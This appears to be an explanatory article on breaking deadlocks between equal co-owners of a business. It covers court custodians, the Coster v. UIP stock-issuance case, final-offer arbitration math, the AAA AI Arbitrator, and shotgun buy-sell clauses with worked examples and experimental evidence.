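TransPerfect is an extreme case. More typically, the court limits the custodian's powers, as Morris James notes about another Delaware decision. For example, the court could authorize the custodian only to run an election of directors or to cast a deciding vote on the disputed subject.

Some laws offer a milder remedy, a provisional director, who is a neutral person a court places on the board, with a vote, until the deadlock ends. The owners keep their shares and their seats. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2003 article in which Susanna Kim proposed a model statute for this remedy. A provisional director suits a board that is stuck on one or two questions, such as the budget or the choice of a chief executive. If two owners disagree about almost everything, the provisional director effectively runs the company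 until one owner leaves, and has to rely on what the owners choose to disclose.

In both remedies, a judge with no stake in the business chooses the person, which solves much of the selection problem but takes months or years. The prospect of going to court also changes what an owner can expect from refusing to compromise. If a lawsuit is likely to end in a sale, an owner with plenty of cash has less to fear from a deadlock than one who would struggle to bid.

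### Breaking the tie with new shares

An owner may try to add a tie-breaking vote without the other's consent. Marion Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of UIP Companies and tied several times when electing directors, according to Justia's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*. Coster asked the Delaware Court of Chancery for a custodian. The board, made up of Schwat and two directors aligned with him, responded by issuing new stock, equal to a third of the company, to one of those directors, Peter Bonnell. Bonnell was a long-time employee and a friend of Schwat.

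After the sale, Coster, Schwat and Bonnell each held a third of the stock. Schwat and Bonnell could together outvote Coster, so there was no longer a tie for a custodian to resolve. Coster sued to cancel the sale. The trial judge found that the board had a conflict of interest and had issued the stock to reduce Coster's share below half, break the tie and end her custodian case, as Justia also reports.

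The judge nevertheless let the sale stand because she thought the price and the process were fair. According to Taft's *Delaware Chancery Approves Deadlocked Board's Stock Issuance Designed to Dilute Shareholder Equity*, she also found that the board had some good-faith reasons for the sale. It wanted to keep and reward an essential employee, it was carrying out a succession plan that the founders had favoured before the quarrel, and it feared that a custodian could put the company in default on some key contracts.

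In 2021, the Supreme Court reversed this decision, holding that a fair price was not enough when a board had interfered with a stockholder's voting power. The trial judge also had to examine the board's motives. In 2022, she found that those motives had been mainly proper and that the board had "compelling justifications" for the sale, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Board Action that Has a Disenfranchising Effect* (2023). Coster appealed again, arguing that the board had mainly wanted to dilute her stake.

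All five judges upheld the sale when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* in June 2023. They found no error in the trial judge's second decision and held that the sale met a new standard. That standard roughly requires a board to act in response to a real threat to the company, for proper motives, and in a reasonable way that does not shut stockholders out of the vote.

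The ruling doesn't let every half-owner do the same. Bonnell was a plausible recipient of the stock, the succession plan was older than the dispute, and the threat to the contracts was specific. A board that issued shares to a director's cousin the week after a tied vote would find the move much harder to justify. Coster still lost her equal share of the votes, and five years of litigation did not restore it.

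She was vulnerable because the board could issue stock without her consent and Schwat's side controlled the board. Alder cannot do this to Birch while each has two of the four directors. But if they add a neutral fifth director with a full vote, Alder's two directors and the neutral could issue new shares by three votes to two. The owners can prevent this by making any new issue of shares a reserved matter, on which the neutral has no vote.

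## Arbitrators and experts who decide the disputed question

An arbitrator settles one dispute with a ruling that binds both owners and then leaves, whereas a neutral director stays on the board and votes on whatever comes up. With an arbitrator, the owners don't have to share control of the company with an outsider for years, but they need to ask a question that an outsider can answer.

### Rights and business policy

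If Birch claims that Alder has underpaid for boxes it took from the packaging plant, an arbitrator can read the price in the contract, check the invoices and work out what Alder owes. But if the owners disagree about whether to build the new production line, the contract doesn't settle the question. Neither owner broke a promise by voting as it did, and the arbitrator would have to decide what is good for a business that other people will run and pay for.

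Scherer writes that disputes between joint-venture partners often arise because the partners have different interests, so no answer is objectively correct. Partners therefore often refuse to let a third party decide commercial or strategic questions. He thinks arbitration is best for legal questions, and for factual or technical ones that a specialist can settle, although it can be hard to find an arbitrator with the right experience.

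He describes two ways to draft around the problem. The contract can send only suitable disputes to arbitration and leave the rest to harsher devices, such as a buyout. Or the partners can decide whether to arbitrate each dispute when it arises, but this will rarely help in a deadlock because an owner who benefits from the tied vote can refuse. According to Scherer, under German company law shareholders may not hand the final decision on essential company matters to an outsider, so a clause that lets an arbitrator choose the company's strategy could be challenged there.

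When a dispute is suitable, arbitration has some advantages over a lawsuit. It is private, and the owners can choose the place, the language and the number of arbitrators. Scherer's model clause offers a version with one arbitrator for disputes of up to €500,000 and several for larger ones. The winner can enforce the ruling abroad under the New York Convention of 1958, which matters if the owners come from different countries. The clause also lets either owner ask a court for temporary protection, such as an order Birch could seek to stop Alder from ordering machinery before the arbitrators have ruled.

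For questions of value or engineering, owners often use expert determination instead. They ask a specialist, such as an accountant or engineer, to answer a defined question and agree in advance to accept the answer. The petroleum engineer in the Australian oil and gas venture does this job. An arbitrator normally decides on the evidence and arguments that the two sides present, whereas an expert can inspect the plant and rely on their own knowledge. Expert determination is usually quicker and cheaper than arbitration, but the answer usually binds the owners only by contract, so if the loser ignores it, the winner may have to sue.

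An expert can even help with a policy disagreement if the owners agree on a test beforehand. For example, the contract might require the plant to add any new line that an independent accountant expects to earn 12% a year on its cost. The accountant then only has to forecast the return, not decide what the owners should want.

The choice of test can decide the outcome. A test based on the owners' combined gain would approve the new production line, while a test that protects each owner from loss would reject it, because Birch would be worse off. The owners still have to argue about policy, but they can do so while drafting the contract, before they know which of them the test will favor.

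Some decisions, such as choosing a chief executive, are hard to reduce to a test. The annual budget is more promising because it comes down to a number, even though no number is correct.

### When the arbitrator can choose any figure

In ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any figure, including one that neither side proposed. If both sides expect a compromise, each has a reason to ask for too much.

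Suppose an arbitrator hears the evidence and thinks the plant needs an operating budget of $10 million. The arbitrator also wants both owners to accept the result, so the award is the average of this figure and the midpoint of the owners' proposals. If Alder asks for $12 million and Birch for $8 million, the award is $10 million. If Alder asks for $13 million and Birch for a moderate $9.5 million, the midpoint is $11.25 million and the award is $10.625 million. Every extra $100,000 that Alder asks for adds $25,000 to the award, so Birch will probably ask for less next year, perhaps $7 million.

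The same expectation can spoil the talks before the hearing. A concession that Birch makes in March may become the starting point for the arbitrator's compromise in June, so Birch has a reason to concede nothing.

These problems arise only if the arbitrator splits the difference. If the arbitrator awarded $10 million whatever the owners proposed, neither owner would gain by exaggerating.

### Why final offers do not always meet

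In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. Americans often call it "baseball" arbitration because baseball uses it to set players' salaries. Only one of the thirty agreements that Ankura reviewed provided for it, but the consultancy thinks it is becoming more common in commercial contracts because it encourages reasonable proposals and quick decisions.

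In final-offer arbitration, an extreme proposal is likely to lose. The standard model shows how the owners' knowledge of the arbitrator affects how moderate their offers become.

Birch proposes a budget *a*, and Alder proposes a larger one, *b*. The arbitrator has a preferred budget, *z*, and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The owners don't know *z*, but they agree on how likely each value is. Let *f* be the probability density of *z*, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that *z* is below *x*. Alder wants to maximize the expected budget, and Birch wants to minimize it.

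The arbitrator picks Birch's offer if *z* is below the midpoint, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2. The average budget is therefore

*a F*(*m*) + *b* (1 − *F*(*m*)).

If Alder raises its offer by a dollar, it gains a dollar whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(*m*). But the midpoint also rises by fifty cents, so Alder now loses some cases that it would have won. The chance of such a case is *f*(*m*)/2, and each one costs Alder the whole gap, *b* − *a*. Alder's best offer balances the two effects:

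1 − *F*(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) *f*(*m*)/2.

Birch faces the same trade-off in the other direction, so its best offer satisfies

*F*(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) *f*(*m*)/2.

The right-hand sides are the same, so *F*(*m*) must equal 1 − *F*(*m*), and both must be one half. The midpoint is therefore the median of the arbitrator's possible preferences, and each owner wins half the time. Substituting one half into either equation gives

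*b* − *a* = 1/*f*(median).

If *z* follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, its density at the median is 1/(*σ*√(2π)), so the gap is *σ*√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations.

Suppose the owners expect the arbitrator to prefer a budget of around $10 million, with a standard deviation of $400,000. Birch offers $9.5 million and Alder offers $10.5 million. If Alder asked for $10.7 million instead, it would win 40% of the time, and the average budget would fall from $10 million to about $9.98 million. If it asked for $10.3 million, it would win 60% of the time, but the average would again be about $9.98 million. The table gives the offers for other arbitrators, in millions of dollars.

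| Standard deviation of the arbitrator's preferred budget | Birch's offer | Alder's offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.87 | 10.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

Offers therefore converge only as far as the arbitrator is predictable. In the last row, the owners are as far apart as they were in ordinary arbitration, when they asked for $8 million and $12 million, but now one of them will get everything it asked for. A contract can make the arbitrator more predictable by listing what the budget should depend on, such as last year's output and the rise in costs. Using the same arbitrator every year would also help, if that person gives reasons.

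Both owners set their offers around the figure they expect the arbitrator to prefer, so the method does not correct for a biased arbitrator. If they expected the arbitrator to prefer $10.6 million, they would offer $10.1 million and $11.1 million. Choosing the arbitrator matters as much as choosing a tie-breaking director.

Barring the arbitrator from compromising also has drawbacks. If the arbitrator's preferred figure is normally distributed, it falls between the two offers about 79% of the time. In the $400,000 example, the chosen budget is on average about $260,000 away from the one the arbitrator thinks best. The owners also face more risk, because the budget always ends up $500,000 above or below the middle. An arbitrator free to impose their own figure would be within $400,000 of the middle about two-thirds of the time.

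An owner who is afraid of losing can make a more moderate offer. If Birch proposed $9.8 million and Alder stayed at $10.5 million, Birch would win about 65% of the time, but the average budget would rise to about $10.05 million, which is worse for Birch. A count of how often each side wins is therefore poor evidence that an arbitrator is biased.

Final offers change little when the question is yes or no, because there is no middle figure to rule out. Attaching terms can turn such a question into one about an amount. For example, Alder could offer Birch $3 million to agree to the new production line, and Birch could ask for $5 million. The owners would have bargained their way to $3 million if spending stopped without a deal, and to $5 million if last year's budget continued, so the arbitrator would partly be deciding which default was the fair starting point.

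### Evidence on whether owners settle

In a laboratory experiment, Ashenfelter, Currie and two colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, found that the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was at least as high as in comparable ordinary arbitration. The result was contrary to what they called conventional wisdom, and to the expectation that owners who dislike risk will be more willing to settle if final offers make arbitration riskier.

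This is a fairly careful comparison. In the published version, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) explain that they used the same underlying distribution of "fair" awards in every system, so the bargainers always faced the same objective uncertainty about the arbitrator. Otherwise, dispute rates might have differed only because one group had a less predictable arbitrator.

However, this design probably also removed the main problem that final offers are meant to solve, because an award drawn from a fixed distribution doesn't move towards whoever makes the more extreme demand. Owners who expect their arbitrator to split the difference might therefore still do better with final offers. Other researchers have also argued that the results may partly reflect how the experimenters told the bargainers about the arbitrator.

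In the ordinary arbitration sessions, disputes were less common when awards varied more. Ashenfelter and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that the bargainers disliked risk on average, so it is a little surprising that final-offer arbitration did not reduce disputes too. This is possibly because a bargainer can limit the risk by making a moderate final offer, but has no such protection when the arbitrator can choose any figure.

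Farber and colleagues also found that disputes were less common when they cost more. Suppose both owners expect an arbitrator to set the payment for the production line at $4 million, and arbitration would cost each of them $100,000. Any payment between $3.9 million and $4.1 million would leave both better off than arbitrating. If arbitration cost $300,000 each, the range would be $3.7 million to $4.3 million, which leaves more room for a deal.

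The drafter's choice of who pays the arbitration fees can influence how often the owners arbitrate. Scherer's model clause lets the partners either split the fees equally or make the loser pay them all. Making the loser pay is simple in final-offer arbitration, because one side always loses outright. It also makes arbitration riskier, which could encourage the owners to settle. But if one owner is much poorer, it may accept a bad deal because it could not afford to lose.

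### The Andersen split

In one of the largest arbitrations between business partners, the award was far from the midpoint between the two sides' positions. Landeo and Spier describe how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen spent the 1990s in a bitter dispute over its strategy and how to divide the profits of its fast-growing consulting practice. In 2000 an arbitrator ruled that the firm should split and that the consulting practice, which became Accenture, had to pay the accounting practice $1 billion. The accounting practice believed it was entitled to $14.5 billion.

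The accounting practice got about 7% of the $14.5 billion it claimed. If the consultants had offered nothing, an arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded $7.25 billion. The practice may have sincerely believed the contract entitled it to the full amount, so the case doesn't prove that it exaggerated. This single award shows that an arbitrator can reject most of a huge claim, but not how often arbitrators do so.

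Because the two practices were splitting up, the arbitrator did not have to choose a common strategy for them, as a board would have. The money was a question about rights. Landeo and Spier mention the case as an example of how a feud distracts managers and employees, a harm that owners easily forget. That harm had been building up for years before the arbitrator ruled.

### The AI Arbitrator

On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered arbitrations since 1926, released AI Arbitrator, a system that drafts awards. It handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely entirely on documents (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and no major arbitration institution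 had previously used an AI tool to generate awards.

A person still issues the award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the process and respond.
2. The claimant submits its evidence and arguments, the other party answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days.
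3. The AI system summarises the submissions, and both parties can check and comment on the summaries.
4. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs the award. It is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The process would take nine weeks if both sides used all their time, not counting the period for comments, any extensions or a counterclaim. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the American Arbitration Association's claim that its AI arbitrator can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40% to 50%. The association's own web page, *AI Arbitrator*, gives a time saving of only 20–25%, along with cost savings of 35–45%.

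The system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so none of these figures had been tested in real cases. The law firm thinks there were no awards partly because both parties must agree to use the system. An owner who gains from a deadlock would probably refuse, so owners who want this process should commit to it in their contract before a dispute arises.

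The human arbitrator has the formal power to decide, but it is hard to know how much the system's draft award influences them. The parties see the summaries of their own submissions but not the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The software also picks the arbitrator from the association's list, although the parties can object to a biased one. Once there are enough cases, publishing how often arbitrators change the draft's result would help show its influence.

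The process is designed for disputes about rights. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association answered "Not yet" when asked whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases. The association plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims. Using it to break a deadlock over next year's budget would be a much bigger step, because there is no comparable collection of past awards on how much a packaging plant should spend.

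Two related options might help deadlocked owners sooner. The rules let the parties agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, so they could hear a neutral opinion without giving up their vetoes. The American Arbitration Association also offers the Resolution Simulator, a separate tool that predicts a decision for one party before it files a case. The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* recommends the simulator for planning and preparing to settle.

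But the simulator works from a single party's submission. If Alder and Birch each used it, both might get an encouraging forecast, because each would have left out the other's best arguments. They would then be less likely to settle. A forecast from a file that both had checked would be more useful. In final-offer arbitration, it would make the arbitrator more predictable and bring the offers closer together. If the arbitrator always followed the software, both owners would end up proposing the budget the software was going to choose.

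## Buy-sell "shotgun" clauses

Unlike arbitration, which leaves both owners in place, a shotgun clause leaves only one. One owner names a price, and the other must either buy the first owner's share or sell their own at that price. In *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Landeo and Spier compare this to sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other picks a piece.

Lawyers like shotgun clauses, but owners seem much less keen to use them. Fleischer and Schneider (2012), in *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations*, trace the clauses to Anglo-American practice and report that German books of sample contracts now recommend them too. They also quote two economists who think a lawyer could be accused of malpractice for not suggesting one.

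### From the notice to the sale

The operating agreement of Omnibus Financial Group, whose owners' dispute led to the American case *Valinote v. Ballis*, contains a typical clause. A member who is unwilling "for any reason" to stay in the company with another member can send that member a written notice stating the value of a 1% interest. The recipient must choose within 30 days whether to buy the sender's whole interest at that rate or sell its own to the sender.

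A shotgun clause doesn't have to make the sender show a deadlock, but according to Fleischer and Schneider, clauses often require a deadlock over a listed major decision. They also report that lawyers recommend a period of negotiation or cooling off before anyone names a price. The contract should also specify what happens if the recipient doesn't reply. For example, silence might count as acceptance or let the sender buy at a lower price.

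Suppose Alder and Birch sign the Omnibus clause for an equally owned business much larger than the packaging plant. In Landeo and Spier's example, the business is worth $400 million while deadlocked and $500 million if either owner has it alone. Alder sends a notice valuing 1% at $5 million, so half costs $250 million.

Let *V* be what the business would be worth to Birch as sole owner, and *p* the price of a half. If Birch buys, it ends up with *V* − *p*. If it sells, it gets *p*. Buying is better if *V* − *p* > *p*, which means *p* < *V*/2. Birch should therefore buy if the price is below half of what the business is worth to it, and otherwise sell. (At exactly half, it makes no difference.)

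Alder can work this out before it sends the notice. The table shows what three prices would bring, in millions of dollars.

| Alder's price for a half | Birch's best reply | Alder ends up with | Birch ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Buy | 225 | 275 |
| 250 | Either | 250 | 250 |
| 275 | Sell | 225 | 275 |

Alder loses by naming a price above or below $250 million. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Valinote* that the possibility of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest".

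Stating the price per 1% makes the clause work for unequal owners too. If Alder owned 99% of the business and Birch 1%, Birch would compare the implied price of the whole business with *V*. The fair result would be $495 million for Alder and $5 million for Birch.

A shotgun clause needs no appraiser, which matters if much of a firm's value lies in what its owners know. A Canadian tax court once strongly preferred the price that two experienced businessmen had reached under such a clause to an appraiser's opinion. One owner can also use the clause without the other's cooperation, whereas either owner can block a negotiation by refusing to talk.

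### When one owner knows more, manages better or has more money

The equal split depends on Alder and Birch being equally well informed, equally able to run the business and equally able to pay for it. Landeo and Spier work out what happens when they are not.

Suppose Alder runs the business and Birch only put up money. There is a 75% chance that the business would be worth $250 million under one owner and a 25% chance that it would be worth $500 million. Alder knows which value is correct, but Birch knows only the odds.

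If Birch names $250 million and the business is worth $500 million, they split the value equally. But if the business is worth $250 million, Alder sells, and Birch ends up with nothing because it has paid the full value of the business for half of it. Naming $250 million therefore leaves Birch with $62.5 million on average. Birch's best price is $125 million, which guarantees it $125 million. If the business then turns out to be worth $500 million, Alder buys and ends up with $375 million, or 75% of the value.

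Birch would be better off if Alder had to name the price. Suppose Birch buys at $125 million and sells at $250 million. If the business is worth $500 million and Alder names $125 million to make it seem less valuable, Birch buys and Alder gets $125 million instead of $250 million. If the business is worth $250 million and Alder names $250 million, Birch sells and Alder is left with nothing. Alder therefore does best to name half the true value, which splits the value equally. Birch expects about $156 million this way, compared with $125 million if it names the price itself. Alder expects about $156 million if it names the price and about $188 million if Birch does, so each wants the other to go first.

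If the owners differ in ability, each wants to be the one who names the price. Suppose both know that the business is worth $500 million if Alder runs it and $400 million if Birch does. If Alder goes first, it can name $201 million for a half share. Birch would be left with only $199 million if it bought, so it sells, and Alder keeps $299 million. If Birch goes first, it can name $249 million. Alder buys, because that leaves it with $251 million. Each owner therefore ends up with $48 million more by naming the price than by responding to it.

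The better-informed owner should name the price if the problem is unequal information, but the less able owner should name it if the problem is unequal ability. These remedies conflict when one owner is both better informed and more able, as the owner who manages the business often is. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, find that in this case the other owner would never choose to name a buy-or-sell price and would rather just offer to sell.

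A contract can also protect an uninformed owner by, for example, requiring an extra payment if the buyer later resells the business at a profit. The law may also help. In a 2002 New York case, one member bought out another and then sold the company for 250% of the stated valuation. The court held that the buyer had owed the other member full disclosure.

The owners' access to money makes the biggest difference. Suppose Alder and Birch each own half of a $500 million business, Alder is rich, Birch is not, and Alder names $10 million as the price of a half. Birch would end up with $490 million if it bought, but if it can't raise $10 million within thirty days, it has to sell its half for that amount. The example is extreme, because a lender should be glad to finance such a purchase, but Birch would find it harder to raise a larger sum in that time. If the most it could raise were $150 million,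 Alder could base the price on Birch's credit rather than the value of the business, naming $151 million and ending up with $349 million.

Contracts typically allow 30 to 60 days, and some let the buyer pay in instalments. In Canada, a firm called the Shotgun Fund specialises in financing owners who receive such notices. Birch could also act first and name $249 million, a price at which Alder should choose to buy. But if Alder chose to sell, Birch couldn't pay, so the contract has to specify what happens when the owner who sent the notice defaults.

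A court may not add these protections for an owner who signs without them. In *D'Angelo v. Leone* (2007), a New York court upheld a shotgun clause even though one owner was richer than the other, because they had not negotiated any terms to protect the poorer one.

### An owner who wants to do harm

A shotgun clause can break a deadlock even when one owner cares more about hurting the other than about money. Suppose Birch would rather leave the business deadlocked, with each half worth $200 million, than make any deal that benefits Alder. Negotiation will fail, but Alder can send a notice offering to buy or sell a half for $250 million. Birch must then buy or sell at that price, and each ends up with $250 million. The clause doesn't help if both owners feel as Birch does, since neither will send the notice.

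A spiteful owner can also abuse the clause, as happened in *Decker v. Decker*, a Wisconsin case from 2006. Frederick and David Decker owned a property company, which Frederick wanted to dissolve and David wanted to keep going. Frederick used the buy-sell clause to name a price of almost three times what David's stake was worth. David agreed to sell, and Frederick refused to pay.

Naming a high price should have hurt Frederick, but a high price only hurts someone who has to pay it. The trial court eventually ordered him to sell his stake to David at fair market value. The judge remarked that Frederick seemed to want very much to harm his brother further, and that this was the only thing the court couldn't give him.

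A penalty for default would have made the trick more expensive. A 2006 Delaware case involved such a penalty, which let the other owner buy the defaulter's stake at a 10% discount. That discount may not deter somebody like Frederick. A required deposit would be more reliable because the other owner would already have the money.

### Who ends up with the business

In the examples about information, the business was worth the same to either owner, but one owner knew more. Economists have also studied owners who each place a private value on the business. They call a dissolution efficient if the owner who values the business most gets it and no money is wasted.

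*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) gives the standard result. If the owners' values are independent and come from the same distribution, equal owners can always dissolve their partnership efficiently, with no outside subsidy and without either expecting to lose by taking part. This becomes impossible if one owner has nearly everything. For two owners whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, it becomes impossible when the larger share exceeds about 79%.

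A sealed-bid auction can give a business to whichever of two equal owners values it more. Suppose each owner's value for the whole business is equally likely to be anything from $400 million to $500 million. Both bid for the whole business, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half of the average bid. An owner who values the business at $490 million does best to bid about $477 million, and one who values it at $480 million does best to bid $470 million. Bids rise with value, so the owner with the higher value wins.

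McAfee's *Amicable Divorce* (1992) showed that the shotgun clause doesn't have this property. With the same range of values, suppose Alder values the business at *v* and names a price that implies a value of *q* for the whole. Birch sells if its own value is below *q*, which happens with probability *s* = (*q* − 400)/100. Alder expects

*s*(*v* − *q*/2) + (1 − *s*)(*q*/2).

Alder's expected payoff is largest when *q* = (*v* + 450)/2, halfway between Alder's value and the average. If Alder values the business at $490 million, it names $235 million for a half, which implies $470 million for the whole. Birch values the business at $480 million, so it buys Alder's half, even though Alder values the business $10 million more.

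On these assumptions the wrong owner gets the business one time in eight. The average loss is only about $1 million, because the mistakes occur when the two values are close. The effect on how the owners share the money is bigger. The owner who receives the notice expects about $11 million more than the one who sends it, which fits McAfee's finding that the recipient has the advantage.

Economists have proposed two changes to the clause. De Frutos and Kittsteiner (2008) argue that it loses less value if the owners first bid to decide who names the price. Fleischer and Schneider report that under this model the partner who values the shares most can end up with all of them. For owners who each have partial information about a common value, Morgan suggests that one owner name the price and a coin toss decide who buys. The owner who names the price then has no reason to set it too high or too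 low, and the other, who no longer chooses whether to buy or sell, can't exploit better information.

It is unclear how much these refinements matter in practice. Brooks and colleagues mention an experiment that found both the shotgun clause and a sealed-bid auction efficient, contrary to the theory. Partnerships may also suffer long before any breakup. In a model that Fleischer and Schneider describe, an owner who expects the partnership to end invests less in it, which makes the end more likely. In another model, partners sometimes do better with no exit clause, because an expensive separation gives them a reason to stay together.

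### Other ways to set the price

Fleischer and Schneider describe the following variants of the basic clause, all invented by lawyers. The last column applies each to Landeo and Spier's business, with two equally well-informed, able and wealthy owners.

| Variant | How it works | Result if Alder starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas shoot-out | Alder offers to buy. Birch accepts or makes a higher offer for Alder's half, and so on. | Bidding stops at about $250 million |
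| Sealed bids | Both submit a bid to an outsider, and the higher bidder buys. | Both bid $250 million |
| Sale shoot-out | Alder offers to sell. If Birch refuses, it must sell to Alder for less. | With a 10% reduction, Alder gets about $263 million and Birch $237 million |
| Deterrent approach | A procedure sets a fair value. Birch can buy below it or sell above it. | With a 20% margin, Alder gets $200 million and Birch $300 million |

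(Americans often use "Texas shoot-out" for the basic clause as well, so owners should read the definition.)

The sale shoot-out rewards whoever starts it, so each owner has a reason to start first. Alder can ask for $263 million because Birch would end up with about $237 million whether it buys or refuses. Under the deterrent approach, Birch can buy Alder's half for $200 million or sell its own for $300 million, and ends up with $300 million either way. Alder gets $200 million, which is what its half was worth during the deadlock, so it gains nothing by starting. That should discourage owners from manufacturing a deadlock, but it also discourages an owner with a good reason to leave.

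Sealed bids are fair only if the owners are alike. In Landeo and Spier's earlier example, the business is probably worth $250 million but might be worth $500 million. If Birch doesn't know which, Birch bids cautiously, because a bid above $125 million for Alder's half risks overpaying. Alder can then win with far less than $250 million even when the business is worth $500 million. If instead Alder is the better manager, Birch bids no more than $200 million and Alder wins with $201 million, the same split Alder could get by sending the first notice under a shotgun clause.

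In one version of the sealed-bid procedure, an independent person estimates the fair value and the owner whose bid is closest to it wins. The owners would then have to guess the estimate, much as parties do in final-offer arbitration.

### Why owners rarely pull the trigger

In 2007 an association of American property trusts reported a survey of its members. All 33 respondents had shotgun clauses in their business agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. The sample is small and covers one industry, but Brooks and colleagues also consulted two leading property lawyers and concluded that even the most experienced lawyers had rarely, if ever, seen a clause triggered. Brooks and colleagues note that the survey doesn't show whether the owners had no serious disputes or resolved them another way.

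Their own explanation is that an owner can do better with an ordinary offer. In the business worth $400 million deadlocked and $500 million otherwise, Alder gets $250 million by using the clause. It can instead offer $201 million for Birch's half and refuse to negotiate. Birch should accept, because its half of the deadlocked business is worth only $200 million. Alder is then left with a net $299 million.

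Carlsberg's purchase of the Russian brewing business it shared with Scottish & Newcastle may be a real example of an owner avoiding a shotgun clause. The joint venture had such a clause, but Carlsberg instead joined Heineken in an offer for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle complained that this breached the venture agreement and started an arbitration, but it accepted the takeover in April 2008 after months of costly talks. Carlsberg had other reasons to want the rest of the company, so the case is only suggestive.

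Brooks and colleagues tested their explanation on 116 students at the University of Alberta. Each pair owned a business worth 150 or 400 tokens, or 100 more if one partner bought the other out. Students exchanged their tokens for cash. One partner could make a single offer, either to buy, to sell or to set a buy-or-sell price. If the other partner refused an ordinary offer, the pair stayed deadlocked. The three groups differed in who knew what the business was worth. The percentages below combine the published rates for the high and low values.

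| Who knew the value | Offers that named a buy-or-sell price | Pairs left in deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 7% | 15% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 16% | 31% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 35% | 30% |

The theory predicted that nobody in this setting would name a buy-or-sell price. Most students didn't, but over a third of the offers from partners who privately knew the business's value did include one. When only the recipient of the offer knew the value, more than half of the valuable businesses stayed deadlocked. The researchers conclude that a compulsory shotgun clause makes sense for owners with similar abilities and finances.

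A student who received a stingy offer in the experiment could only accept or refuse it. Under the Omnibus clause, Birch could also answer Alder's $201 million offer with its own notice naming $250 million, so Alder's bluff would fail if Birch was well informed and had the money. The experiment therefore best explains why an owner avoids the clause when the other owner is also unlikely to use it.

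Two later experiments examined who should name the price. In *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Landeo and Spier had 62 subjects play a game in which one partner had to name a buy-or-sell price. The business was worth either 250 or 500 tokens under a single owner, and only one partner knew which.

| Value | Who named the price | Equal splits | Average for the uninformed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Informed partner | 60% | 137 |
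| 250 | Uninformed partner | 82% | 113 |
| 500 | Informed partner | 40% | 258 |
| 500 | Uninformed partner | 7% | 139 |

When the business was valuable, the uninformed partner did far better if the informed one named the price. Landeo and Spier say that the informed partners truthfully revealed what they knew, but this slightly overstates their honesty, since an honest price for the valuable business was 250 and the average was 214. Naming a lower price didn't benefit the informed partners, who ended up with slightly less than half.

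Real clauses usually don't say who must name the price. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) compared a group in which the informed partner had to name a price with one in which each partner chose whether to, with a coin toss if both wanted to. When partners could choose, neither named a price in 24% of cases, twice the predicted rate, and the business stayed deadlocked. Uninformed partners chose not to name a price 63% of the time, and informed partners 33%. Equal splits occurred in 10% of cases, compared with 28% when the informed partner had to name the price, and the uninformed partner's average payoff was 389 tokens instead of 453.

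This experiment had only 36 subjects and one session per group, so a quirk of one session could explain part of the difference. The partners also had only one chance to act in each round. Real owners can wait and try again, though waiting costs them money.

### Clauses in court

Owners often can't tell in advance which of them will know more about the business when a dispute begins. A judge can tell at that point, so Landeo and Spier want courts to order shotgun sales and choose which owner names the price.

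Canadian courts already order shotgun sales. In *Kinzie v. Dells* (2010), a court in British Columbia explained that the party in the best position to value the business normally makes the first offer. If the buyer could not find the money within 90 days, the business would go on the open market. American examples are rare. In *Fulk v. Washington Service Associates* (2002), a Delaware court accepted a custodian's plan for a company with two equal shareholders. The operating owner's side would name the price, and Bernard Fulk, who had supplied the finance, would choose whether to buy or sell. Fulk needed the option to sell because the other side had threatened to leave and compete if he took over.

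There is less case law in Europe. In 2009 the Vienna Court of Appeal approved a clause in a private company's articles and allowed its entry in the commercial register. The owner who started the procedure could set the price without regard to the company's market or book value, but the court saw "checks and balances" in how the clause set the price. German courts had not ruled on these clauses by 2012, and some German lawyers doubted whether all of them were valid, according to Fleischer and Schneider.

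Other laws can make a valid clause unfair. If a country limits foreign ownership, a foreign partner may be unable to buy and can only sell. Its local partner knows this and can name a low price, just as a rich owner can with a poor one. Tax can have a similar effect if it makes buying or selling much more expensive for one side.

### The clause as a threat

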